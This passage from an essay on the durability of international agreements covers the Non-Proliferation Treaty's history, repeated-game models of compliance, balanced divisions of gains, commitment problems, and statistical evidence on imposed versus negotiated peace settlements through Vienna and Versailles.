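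The opponents did receive concessions: a fuller review process, a statement of principles calling for bans on nuclear tests and on producing material for nuclear weapons, and a resolution urging a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Craig and colleagues dismiss these as face-saving because none of the disarmament pledges was binding. In 1995 Switzerland said it expected that by 2000 both bans would be in force and the five nuclear-weapon states would have agreed on a timetable for reducing their arsenals. None of this had happened by 2024.

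Christopher Westdal, the Canadian ambassador, who worked for the extension, disputed this account. He admitted that powerful countries had applied pressure but called the idea of a massive power play "simplistic". Some states had their own reasons for supporting the extension. South Africa had recently dismantled its nuclear weapons and had an obvious interest in other countries remaining without them. Italy said that its old objection no longer held because the danger now came from the spread of nuclear weapons rather than the superpowers' arms race.

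American dominance in the 1990s also cannot explain how the treaty survived its first 25 years. Craig and colleagues themselves say that Washington was more lenient in those years, and overlooked Pakistan's weapons programme because it needed Pakistan against the Soviet Union. They are more convincing on why so many of the remaining states joined in the 1990s. Brazil had long condemned the treaty as discriminatory but joined in 1998, after the extension had made the inequality permanent. A leading historian of Brazil's nuclear policy attributes the decision mainly to international pressure and the promise of closer relations with Washington.

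### North Korea's withdrawal

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea, which joined in 1985, is the only state to have used it. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993 after North Korea had refused access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused again, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 11 June, a day before the notice ran out, it suspended the withdrawal in a joint statement with the United States.

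Nearly ten years later, the arrangement with Washington broke down. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, North Korea ordered the inspectors out in late December 2002 and announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003. This time it gave no notice, arguing that it had only paused its 1993 withdrawal. In its official statement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, North Korea blamed the United States for abandoning commitments to stop nuclear threats and end its hostility. North Korea also said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons "at this stage", but it tested one in October 2006.

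North Korea's withdrawal fits both explanations of why states stay. It said that it did not get the security it needed, and the strong states failed to stop it from leaving. But it had broken the inspection rules while still a member, so its complaint may have been a pretext. The feared rush of withdrawals did not follow. By a rough count, members have spent more than 7,000 state-years under the treaty and one has left, a hazard rate of less than 0.02% a year for each member. Iraq, Libya and Iran all pursued secret nuclear work without leaving, so members have complied less consistently than they have stayed.

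### The 2026 review conference

The latest review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important cause was a sentence in the draft that permanently ruled out nuclear weapons for Iran. The United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer included a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to a decision. "My goal was to make everyone equally unhappy," he said in closing remarks quoted in NTI's *Three Strikes*.

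Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* notes that earlier conferences had also failed, but never three in a row. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) argues that a single regional issue caused each of the last three failures: the Middle East in 2015, a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation in 2022, and Iran this year. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious disarmament talks. The final draft had already softened the language about the five states' obligations, IPS News reported, so the non-nuclear states would have got little even if it had passed.

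None of this affects the treaty's legal force, because it has not needed renewal since 1995. It may still affect whether the parties keep complying, and Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". Iran could soon become the second state to leave. In November 2026 members of its parliament debated withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reports that ten days later a senior member said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leadership. Another member had questioned the treaty's value after the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

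### Enough for the weak, or enforcement by the strong

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows that an arrangement can last without equal capability among its members. It is less clear whether the treaty has lasted because the weaker states get enough from it or because the stronger states enforce it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's large and stable membership suggests that non-nuclear states get enough from it. Most members never tried to build a bomb, and it is hard to believe that only fear of Washington keeps Switzerland or New Zealand from doing so. The superpowers could not dictate a permanent treaty in 1968, when other states had alternatives. On the other hand, non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the five recognised nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm, yet almost none has left. Either that promise mattered less to them than their neighbours'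 restraint, or they thought leaving would do them too much harm.

Enforcement matters most for the few states that wanted the bomb anyway. Libya gave up its programme under sanctions and threats, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on the grounds that it had or would soon have weapons of mass destruction. North Korea got its weapons but suffered heavily for it. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the two explanations cannot be fully separated, because the other members benefit from the restraint of those few. That seems the most plausible account of the case, and it means most members get enough from the treaty partly because someone else polices the rest.

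Nobody has yet seen how the treaty would do without a strong enforcer. The Soviet Union's collapse left the United States freer to apply pressure. Enforcement may now be weakening. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, argue that American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons is becoming less effective, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the great powers is eroding the cooperation on which the regime rests. If enforcement weakened and states that could build a bomb stayed in the treaty, that would be much better evidence for the bargain than any so far.

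### A version of the claim that evidence can test

If balance means that each party gains enough, the claim that balanced arrangements last longer could be true by definition. Whenever a party left, its departure would be treated as proof that it was not gaining enough, so no evidence could count against the claim. To test the claim, a researcher has to estimate each party's gains and outside option using only what was known before the outcome.

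It also matters which parties are dissatisfied. The NPT survived the loss of North Korea, but a bilateral agreement ends if either party leaves. Avoiding a threatened harm should not count as a gain, because then an arrangement that a defeated country accepts only under threat of force could qualify as balanced.

The revised claim is that, among agreements of similar depth, an agreement lasts longer if every party able to wreck it does better by staying than by leaving, even without threats from another party. If this is right, equal ceilings and equal votes should help only as far as they affect what the parties gain. Terms that rest on a threat should fail when the state making the threat weakens or loses interest. Terms that rest on benefits should survive such a change, but they should be vulnerable when a new technology or a shift in power gives one party a better option outside the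 agreement.

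## When an agreement enforces itself

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it even though no authority can compel it to. As the economist Lester Telser defines it, such an agreement remains in force only as long as each party believes that continuing is better for it than ending. The parties also judge for themselves whether someone has broken the terms. The argument that balanced agreements last longer is about agreements of this kind, and it has four premises:

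1. No authority can force a state to keep a treaty.
2. A state therefore keeps a treaty only while doing so pays.
3. The least satisfied party breaks it first.
4. The most durable division of the gains therefore leaves no party much more tempted to cheat than another.

The premise that no authority enforces agreements between states is mostly right, but states face some enforcement, such as authorised trade retaliation and the superpowers' pressure on states that wanted nuclear weapons. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, quotes Chayes and Chayes, who thought it inconceivable that governments would work so hard on treaties unless they expected to be bound by them. But the World Trade Organization leaves retaliation to its members, and a superpower punishes a violation only when it wants to. The argument can include such penalties as another disadvantage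 of cheating.

The claim that a state keeps a treaty only while it benefits is less certain, because factions within a state can have different interests. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a country with two factions, in which winning a war helps the faction in power to stay there. That faction may choose war over a settlement that would be better for the country, because it expects a larger share of a smaller total. A government could break a treaty for the same reason. But officials often keep applying a treaty out of habit or because it is law, without asking each year whether the state still benefits.

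A party's incentive to leave depends on how its share compares with what it could get outside the agreement, so the party with the smallest share is not always the first to leave. In Powell's (1996) bargaining model, the probability of war depends on the gap between the existing division of benefits and the distribution of power. When the two roughly match, neither state can expect to gain enough by force to make up for what it would lose in the fighting. The least satisfied party is therefore the one with the most to gain from breaking the agreement, even if it already has a large share.

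The premise about the best division needs some arithmetic, because "equally tempted" has no clear meaning until we can measure temptation.

### The repeated game

Suppose that two states decide every year whether to comply with an agreement or cheat. In any single year each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both comply than if both cheat. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use the standard letters for a state's payoff in one year:

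- T, the temptation, is what it gets if it cheats while the other complies.
- R, the reward, is what it gets if both comply.
- P, the punishment, is what it gets if both cheat, which is the same as having no agreement.
- S, the "sucker's payoff", is what it gets if it complies while the other cheats.

T is the largest of the four, followed by R, P and S. In the examples below, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 unless stated otherwise.

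The discount factor, δ, is the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will continue. If a government values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's, and sees a 95% chance that the two states will still be dealing with each other, its δ is about 0.9. A payoff of R every year is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ), so with δ = 0.9, three points a year are worth 30.

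Now suppose that each state complies until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats. A state that complies gets R every year. A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later year. Complying is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the example, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what a state gains in the year it cheats, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the other state retaliates. The agreement therefore holds if both governments value a payoff next year at least half as much as the same payoff this year.

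People in laboratory experiments respond to this threshold, though less sharply than the formula implies. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers in which 2,415 people played such games, with a known chance that each game would continue for another round. By the seventh game, 49% of players cooperated in the opening round when δ was above the threshold and 14% when it was below. Cooperation also varied greatly among games above the threshold. With δ at 0.875, 86% cooperated in one version and about a third in two others, where players gained more by cheating and lost more by being cheated.

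The cost of being cheated does not appear in the formula, because the formula takes for granted that the other side will comply until someone cheats. A state that doubts this has to think about S. If it considers the other equally likely to retaliate only when provoked or to cheat from the start, complying pays only if

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

This raises the threshold in the example from 0.5 to 0.6. If the state would lose five points by complying alone, rather than getting nothing (S = −5), the threshold is 0.8. Distrust can therefore make an agreement fail even when both sides would have kept it. Unlike the players in most of these experiments, governments can talk first, and Andres finds that a different threshold predicts cooperation better when players can communicate.

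### Dividing the gains

When both states comply, they get six points a year between them. If the treaty gives one state 4.5 and the other 1.5, and nothing else changes, the favoured state's threshold falls to (5 − 4.5)/4 = 0.125, while the other's rises to (5 − 1.5)/4 = 0.875. The agreement holds only if both states comply, so whether it holds depends on the higher threshold.

With δ = 0.9, even this lopsided agreement holds. In standard theory it is as stable as the equal one, because stability depends only on whether δ is above the threshold, not on how far above. The experiments in Bruttel's *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?* support the more intuitive view that cooperation is more fragile when the threshold is higher.

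The margin should matter partly because circumstances change. Suppose a state finds a new ally or a new weapon, which improves its outside option, P. With δ = 0.9, a state that gets 3 from the agreement keeps it until P has risen from 1 to about 2.8, while a state that gets 1.5 starts to cheat once P passes 1.1. Over several decades a small improvement is much more likely than a large one, so the lopsided agreement should usually end sooner. The link between balance and durability depends on such shocks, because both agreements would last forever if nothing changed.

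Equal shares are no longer best when the outside options differ. Suppose state A would get 2.5 a year without an agreement and state B only 0.5. If each gets 3 under the treaty, A's threshold is 2/2.5 = 0.8 and B's is 2/4.5 = 0.44. A is now the more tempted of the two, even though the shares are equal. To make the temptations equal, let A's share be x and B's 6 − x, and solve

(5 − x)/(5 − 2.5) = (5 − (6 − x))/(5 − 0.5).

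The solution is x ≈ 3.57, which leaves 2.43 for B and gives both a threshold of 0.57.

| Outside options (A, B) | Shares (A, B) | A's threshold | B's threshold | Lowest δ at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1 | 4.5, 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 2.5, 0.5 | 3, 3 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 2.5, 0.5 | 3.57, 2.43 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

In this model, an agreement is balanced when the shares fit each side's outside options, whether or not the shares are equal. The idea comes from Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), and economists who study cartels call it balanced temptation. Fearon reaches a similar result for treaties. Between equally powerful states, even terms are the easiest to enforce, but a state that would suffer badly without an agreement will keep one that favours the other side. That is consistent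 with how long the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted, as its weaker members had few good alternatives.

Inequality between the parties need not make an agreement harder to sustain. The threshold in the table rises to 0.57 because the two outside options together are worth 3 instead of 2. If they were worth 1.5 and 0.5, shares of 3.25 and 2.75 would bring both thresholds back to 0.5, the same as for two identical states. *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes* (Guigou and de Lamirande, 2015) models two managers who collude although their pay contracts give them different incentives. For a given average, a larger difference between the contracts even makes collusion easier to sustain, provided that the managers adjust their market shares to that difference.

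The parties may not choose the balanced division. Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, calls Friedman's rule an ad hoc assumption that greatly oversimplifies how firms negotiate. In Andersson's model, a more patient firm can hold out for more.

The most durable division depends on what kind of shock is coming, which a negotiator has to guess. Equal temptation protects best against a fall in δ that affects both states, such as a general loss of confidence in the future. If the main danger is that either state's outside option might improve, the safest division at δ = 0.9 gives A 3.9 and B 2.1. Either outside option could then rise by about 1.3 before the state holding it cheated.

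### Cheating that nobody notices

A state can cheat for longer than a year if the other is slow to find out. If cheating goes undetected for k years, the cheat collects T in each of them before its payoff drops to P. The condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the original payoffs, δ must be at least 0.5 if the delay is one year, 0.87 if it is five years and 0.93 if it is ten. Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time.

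Balanced agreements can hold even when violations take longer to detect. At δ = 0.9, an equal agreement between identical states survives a detection delay of up to six years, while one that divides the gains 4.5 to 1.5 survives a delay of only one year. Inspections can shorten the delay, but they may also expose secrets to a rival.

### A prize that retaliation cannot take back

Retaliation deters cheating only if the victim can still retaliate afterwards. Fearon points out that this condition fails in many civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal and captures the state can permanently weaken or destroy its opponents. The same problem would arise between states if cheating could win a lasting advantage.

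To see how much this changes, suppose that a secret programme has a chance q of winning a permanent prize worth 100 in total. If it fails, the other state discovers it and both cheat from then on. With δ = 0.9, complying is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and failure is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agreement deters cheating only if

100q + 10(1 − q) ≤ 30,

which means that q must be below about 22%. For a state that gets only 1.5 a year from the agreement, complying is worth 15, and a chance of success above 6% is enough to make cheating attractive. A lasting prize thus makes an unfavourable share more dangerous.

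Greater patience may not help here. At δ = 0.9, a prize of 100 is worth the same as ten points a year forever. If the prize comes as that yearly stream, a more patient government values both the prize and the agreement more highly. The two effects cancel, so the limit stays at 22% whatever the value of δ.

The length of the advantage matters far more. If success brought ten points a year for only three years, after which the other state caught up and each state got one point a year, success would be worth about 34 points. The agreement would then deter any attempt with less than an 82% chance of success. With a thirty-year advantage, that threshold falls to 23%, almost the same as for a permanent one. A long lead therefore makes the race more attractive and the agreement harder to keep. It is uncertain whether frontier AI offers a prize of this kind.

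Suspicion lowers the limit further. If a complying state sees a 5% chance each year that its rival's secret programme will succeed and leave it with nothing, complying is worth only about 21. If failure is still worth 10, the state will cheat if its chance of success is 12%, even though its own ambitions have not changed.

### When power shifts

A commitment problem arises when a state cannot credibly promise not to use greater power later. Powell explains it with a model Fearon published in 1995. Two states divide something worth one point a year. Either can go to war, and the winner takes all of it from then on, but war destroys a share d of the thing's value. A state that wins with probability p can therefore expect p(1 − d) a year from fighting. Because war destroys value, some divisions always give both states more than fighting would.

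Let d be 20% and δ be 0.9, and suppose that a rising state would win a war with a probability of 0.3 today, but 0.7 from next year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year, or 5.6 in total. If it waits, it can get at most the full 1 point this year and 0.44 a year after that, because the rising state will then insist on at least the 0.56 a year it could get by fighting. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.44/(1 − 0.9), or about 5.0, so the declining state attacks.

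Both states would have been better off with a permanent division that gave the declining state 0.6 and the rising state 0.4. The rising state would sign this today, when war would bring it only 0.24 a year. But next year it could get 0.56 by fighting, so it would demand new terms. The declining state knows this and does not believe the rising state's promise to keep the division.

The outcome depends on how fast power shifts. If the same change took four years, in steps of 0.1, the declining state could take everything during those years and 0.44 afterwards, a total worth 6.3, so it would prefer to wait. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the states save by not fighting. For very patient states in this example, the critical shift is 0.25.

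Powell shows that the same mechanism operates when striking first brings a large advantage, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike. It can also operate when the thing in dispute is a source of power. Small concessions that change the military balance gradually need not lead to war, since the states can adjust the terms at each step. Giving up a mountain pass or a strategic plateau is more dangerous because it may change the balance all at once.

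Misjudgement is the main rival explanation for why states fight when a bargain would leave both sides better off. Powell accepts that it matters but doubts that it explains every case. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it learned his aims. Misjudgement is also a poor explanation for long civil wars, because after a few years the two sides usually know each other's strength.

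Shifting power limits what a balanced division can achieve. Terms that reflect what each side could get without an agreement today may be badly wrong in five years, and if both sides expect this, the agreement may fail before power has shifted. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to AI and warns of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

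### A long future makes bargaining harder

Patient governments find an agreement easier to keep, but they may take longer to reach one. Fearon models cooperation in two stages. In the first, two states each prefer a different deal, and both hold out, worse off without an agreement, until one gives in. In the second, they enforce the deal as in the repeated game. If the deal will last, a state that gets its preferred version enjoys the extra benefit for many years, while another year of delay does comparatively little harm. Both states therefore have reason to hold out.

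In one of Fearon's examples, a state gets 1 a year from the deal it prefers, 0 from the other deal and −5 without an agreement. Measured against having no agreement, the preferred deal is only 20% better than the other. If both states discount the future by 10% a year, the average delay before they agree is one year in the model's slowest outcome. The delay is two years at a discount rate of 5% and ten years at 1%.

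Fearon sees this pattern in the early Cold War. The superpowers expected to face each other for a long time, which should have helped them to cooperate, but they continued an expensive arms race. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and concluded that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Monitoring problems also hindered agreement, but Fearon thinks they mattered less than the hope of better terms later. The United States and the European Community behaved similarly in world trade talks in the 1980s and early 1990s, missing repeated deadlines while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

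The evidence is mixed. A survey of cartels by Levenstein and Suslow, which Andersson quotes, found that bargaining problems ended about a quarter of them and were much more likely than secret cheating to undermine collusion. But Drezner (2000) found that economic sanctions imposed jointly by several countries failed mainly because governments backslid or private firms evaded the rules, rather than because of bargaining over the terms.

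Fearon also acknowledges a selection problem like the one Downs and colleagues raised about compliance. States that expect an agreement to be unenforceable may not negotiate at all, or may sign something vague for political effect. Bargaining will therefore seem the main obstacle in the serious negotiations that scholars study. The result also depends on how the states bargain, since in models where they can propose any compromise and know each other's interests, they usually agree at once.

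If Fearon is right, the prospect of a durable agreement gives each side a reason to hold out for a larger share. A long delay is especially harmful when the technology keeps advancing, because what each side could get without a deal may change before they agree on terms that reflect it. Talks among several states can go faster, since a state that holds out risks exclusion. In the 1980s, France and Germany pressured Britain in talks on the European single market by threatening to form a separate free trade area.

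### The dispute over relative gains

So far each state has cared only about its own payoff. Many scholars of the realist school think that rivals also care about who gains more, because today's partner may use its gains against them tomorrow. Joseph Grieco, the best-known advocate of this view, expressed it as a formula. If a state gets V and its partner gets W, its utility is

U = V − w(W − V),

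where w measures how much the state minds falling behind.

Even a moderate concern with relative gains makes cooperation much harder. With w = 0.5 and the original payoffs, a state that cheats a compliant partner gets 5 points and a lead of 5, which raises T to 7.5. R and P stay at 3 and 1 because the two states are level in both cases, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.69. If the agreement gives one state 4.5 and the other 1.5, the loser's utility from complying is 1.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 0. This is less than it would get with no agreement, so it will refuse these terms however patient it is. Concern with relative gains therefore strengthens the case for balance and brings the balance required closer to plain equality.

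Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated how much relative gains matter. Snidal had argued that they seriously obstruct cooperation only when very few states are involved, because a state with many partners and rivals loses little if one of them gets slightly ahead. Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions left the realist argument unanswered. Powell questioned whether states must value relative gains for their own sake to worry about them. A state that cares only about its own welfare will still worry about a partner's gains if the partner could later turn them into a military threat.

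Fearon similarly treats relative gains as a commitment problem. They block an agreement only if the state that gains more cannot promise not to exploit its advantage and the states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative power. Fearon finds little evidence for fears of such exploitation in Grieco's study of American and European trade talks, where each side bargained hard for its own industries but neither expected military danger from the other.

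Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, considers the distinction between absolute and relative gains unhelpful because any division of a disputed thing is a relative loss for somebody. If India accepts the status quo in a dispute with China, for example, China keeps what it has and India gets less than it wants. This argument is reasonable for a fixed piece of land. It works less well for an agreement that creates new benefits, because both sides can gain while the balance of power between them shifts. Two military rivals negotiating alone have the most reason to worry about such a shift, since neither can make up the loss against a third party.

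## Imposed and negotiated settlements compared

Wars allow the most direct test of whether balanced arrangements last longer, because some end with a victor dictating terms and others end in a bargain. Most statistical studies have found that fighting resumes sooner after a compromise than after a victory, which is the opposite of what we would expect if losers overturned bad terms as soon as they could.

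Researchers in these studies record how a war ended, which they can observe, rather than how much each side gained from the terms. This does not measure balance itself, because a negotiated settlement can be lopsided and a victor can offer generous terms. The studies also measure how long the parties go without fighting again, whether or not their agreement survives.

### Peace between states

In 1948 one Arab–Israeli ceasefire failed within three months, while the next lasted for years. Peace has often broken down between India and Pakistan but has held between North and South Korea. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) asked whether the terms of a ceasefire help explain such differences.

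Fortna used survival analysis to study how long peace lasted after wars between states that ended between 1946 and 1997, controlling for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was and how strong each side was. Peace lasted longer under stronger agreements. Measures that helped included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from third parties and joint commissions for settling disputes. A demilitarised zone makes a surprise attack harder, for instance, and a joint commission lets officers deal with a shooting incident before it escalates.

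In *Peace Time* (2018, first published in 2004), Fortna found that states usually put more work into an agreement when the prospects for peace are poor. This answers the objection that states sign strong agreements only when they already expect peace. It also means that a simple comparison would make strong agreements look less effective than they are. However, Fortna also found that peace lasts longer after a decisive victory than after a draw, although good terms can lengthen the peace after a draw.

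Other researchers doubt that such measures matter most. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, argue that peace will be precarious if a government believes another war would bring it better terms, whatever rewards and penalties the agreement contains. They found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail if they resulted from third-party pressure, and lasted longer after wars in which one side had consistently won the battles. In those wars both sides could see what further fighting would bring, whereas outside pressure may stop a war while one side still expects to gain from it.

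This result fits Powell's view that peace depends on how well the division of benefits matches the distribution of power. It undermines the claim that an even split makes peace last longer. After a one-sided war, the terms that match the distribution of power are one-sided too, so a mediator who insists on something closer to an even split may shorten the peace.

The finding most at odds with the claim is that peace lasted longer when a war ended with a foreign power replacing the loser's government. It comes from *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008), which expanded Fortna's data to cover every period of peace after a ceasefire between states from 1914 to 2001. The effect faded over time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy. An article published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a network for scholars of diplomacy and security, attributes the fading to changes of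 leadership in both countries, after which their interests no longer match and old disputes return.

Lo and colleagues also found that the strength of a ceasefire agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted, which contradicts Fortna. There have been few wars between states, so adding one more variable, or three decades that include both world wars, can change an estimate considerably. The finding on imposed terms has more support. *Not All Peace Years Are Created Equal* (Peterson and Quackenbush, 2010) describes recent research as showing that imposed settlements do more for peace than other kinds.

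### Why imposed terms can last

The argument for balance assumes that a loser who dislikes the terms will eventually be able to act against them. But a crushing victory can leave the loser unable to fight, and a new government may not want to. The revised claim allows for the first possibility because it covers only parties *able to wreck* the agreement. The popular claim that winner-take-all terms are fragile makes no such exception, and these studies count against it.

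Force alone may not have kept the peace in the best-known cases. E-International Relations, a website for students and scholars of world politics, cites Germany, Japan and Italy after 1945 as examples of successful regime change. All three soon received American aid and protection and gained access to Western markets. A dataset classes their settlements as imposed, although by the late 1950s each country had good reasons of its own to keep to the new order. The contrast between puppet governments and democracies also suggests that force alone is not enough, because an arrangement that depends on controlling another country's leader weakens when that leader falls.

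Selection also complicates the comparison, because a victor can usually replace a government only after winning completely. Part of the apparent effect of regime change may therefore come from the loser's exhaustion. Even if the two states stay at peace, the defeated one may fall into civil war. According to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, more than 40% of states in which foreigners impose a new regime have a civil war within ten years.

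### Peace within states

Civil wars are far more common than wars between states, so they provide more cases. In 1993 the political scientist Robert Harrison Wagner argued that victory should bring a more stable peace than negotiation, because a defeated side has little capacity to start again, while each side in a power-sharing deal keeps enough of its organisation to return to war. Roy Licklider tested this on civil wars since 1945 and found that fighting was much less likely to resume after a military victory than after a negotiated settlement, but only in wars over identity, such as ethnicity or religion. In those wars, victory was also more likely to lead to genocide.

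Toft's *Peace through Security* extended the test to 117 civil wars that started after 1940 and had ended by 2000. To be included, a war had to kill an average of at least 1,000 people a year in battle, and the stronger side had to suffer at least 5% of the deaths, a threshold that excludes massacres. Toft counted a war as ending in victory if one side admitted defeat, in a negotiated settlement if the sides agreed on how to govern the country, and in a ceasefire if they agreed only to stop fighting.

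| How the war ended | Wars | Resumed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government victory | 46 | 8 | 17% |
| Rebel victory | 35 | 2 | 6% |
| Negotiated settlement | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 12 | 4 | 33% |

Across both kinds of victory, peace failed in 12% of cases. In a Cox model that controls for the war's length, death toll and aims, and for foreign intervention, peace after a victory broke down at about 28% of the rate after other endings. The settlements' higher failure rate is more striking because two-thirds of them dated from the 1990s and so had less time to fail.

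The sample is small, however. If two of the seven failed settlements had held, the failure rate for settlements would have been 21%, not far above the rate for government victories. Most settlements also held (17 of the 24).

*Why peace endures*, a larger study of more recent wars by Caplan and Hoeffler, confirms part of the pattern. It covers 205 periods of peace that followed internal conflicts ending between 1990 and 2013. The study includes conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths a year, which partly explains why half of the periods had ended within about twelve years. Peace after settlements, including ceasefires, broke down at 2.76 times the rate of peace after victories. Peace was least durable after conflicts that petered out without a victor or an agreement, breaking down at about four times the rate of peace after victories.

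But the difference between settlements and victories was no longer statistically significant when Caplan and Hoeffler restricted the analysis to the roughly 135 periods for which they knew whether the conflict was ethnic. They also found some evidence that government victories were more stable than rebel ones, the reverse of Toft's finding, but they had only nine rebel victories. Toft's gap would also have closed if four more of the 35 had failed.

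Toft's explanation is that negotiated settlements reward former enemies for keeping the peace but do little to punish whoever breaks it, while most victors threaten the losers with punishment but offer them little. Toft believes rebel victors did best because they combined rewards with threats, and that negotiators should add credible threats to their settlements. In the repeated game, this means lowering the payoff for cheating rather than dividing the gains more equally.

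Peacekeepers can be one such deterrent. Caplan and Hoeffler found that settlements without United Nations peacekeepers broke down at about 2.7 times the rate of victories, while settlements with them broke down at a little over half the rate of victories. This estimate depends on only 20 settlements, and the UN may have sent peacekeepers to the more promising ones.

### Power-sharing and military victory

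Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie appear to reach the opposite conclusion about balance. They studied 38 civil wars settled by negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and counted how many of four kinds of power (political, military, territorial and economic) each settlement divided between the former enemies. A settlement might reserve cabinet posts for the rebels, merge their fighters into the army, give a region autonomy or set rules for sharing oil revenue. The more kinds of power a settlement divided, the longer peace was likely to last.

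This is consistent with the findings on victory, because Hartzell and Hoddie compared negotiated settlements with one another, whereas Licklider and Toft compared them with victories. If power-sharing halved the risk that a settlement would fail, Caplan and Hoeffler's ratio of 2.76 would fall to 1.38, so settlements with power-sharing would still break down at a higher rate than victories. Balance could therefore help those who have to negotiate, even though peace lasts longer after a victory.

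It is less certain which kind of power-sharing works. Caplan and Hoeffler cite a study by Philip Martin in which dividing territory and military forces helped more than pacts among political leaders. Another study, by Desirée Nilsson, found that including every rebel group in an agreement did not necessarily make peace last longer. Caplan and Hoeffler themselves found no evidence that regional autonomy helped.

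Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Peter Wallensteen, a peace researcher at the University of Notre Dame, judges peace by security and respect for human dignity as well as the absence of war. By that standard, he finds negotiated settlements more likely than victory to produce peaceful conditions, according to the Kroc Institute's *New Book Examines Conditions for Lasting Peace*. Toft, however, found that settlements did not generally lead to more democracy or economic growth.

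Civil wars are a weak guide to relations among great powers. States keep their armies after signing a treaty, so they can still retaliate against a violation. As Fearon pointed out, the factions in a civil war often cannot. Victory is much less final between great powers. A government can scatter or imprison defeated rebels, but a defeated great power still has its people, factories and universities. Two nuclear-armed rivals could hardly fight to a decisive victory, and no UN force could stand between the United States and China as it can between a government and rebels.

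### Vienna and Versailles

The settlements of 1815 and 1919 both followed the defeat of a great power, and admirers of the first often use it to show what was wrong with the second.

After Napoleon's first defeat, in 1814, the victors let France keep its borders of 1792 and demanded no indemnity. They restored the Bourbon monarchy, and its foreign minister, Talleyrand, was soon negotiating as an equal at the Congress of Vienna. In January 1815 France signed a secret alliance with Britain and Austria against Russia and Prussia. Napoleon's return that spring led to harsher terms. France lost some more territory, had to pay 700 million francs and accepted an army of occupation for up to five years. It paid early, and in 1818 the troops left and France joined the regular meetings of the great powers. The great powers did not fight each other again until 1854.

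The Allies negotiated the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 without Germany. Germany lost about 13% of its territory in Europe and had to pay reparations, which the Allies set at 132 billion gold marks in 1921. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, submarines and military aircraft. It presented these limits as a first step towards disarmament by all countries, a promise that the other powers did not keep.

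The disarmament terms formally lasted fifteen years but held for much less, because Germany started to evade them long before Hitler took power in 1933. The army ran a general staff under another name, and in the 1920s it trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, out of reach of the Allied inspectors, who left Germany in early 1927. In October 1933 Germany walked out of the world disarmament conference, and in March 1935 Hitler openly announced an air force and conscription. A year later he sent troops into the Rhineland, the border region that the treaty had demilitarised.

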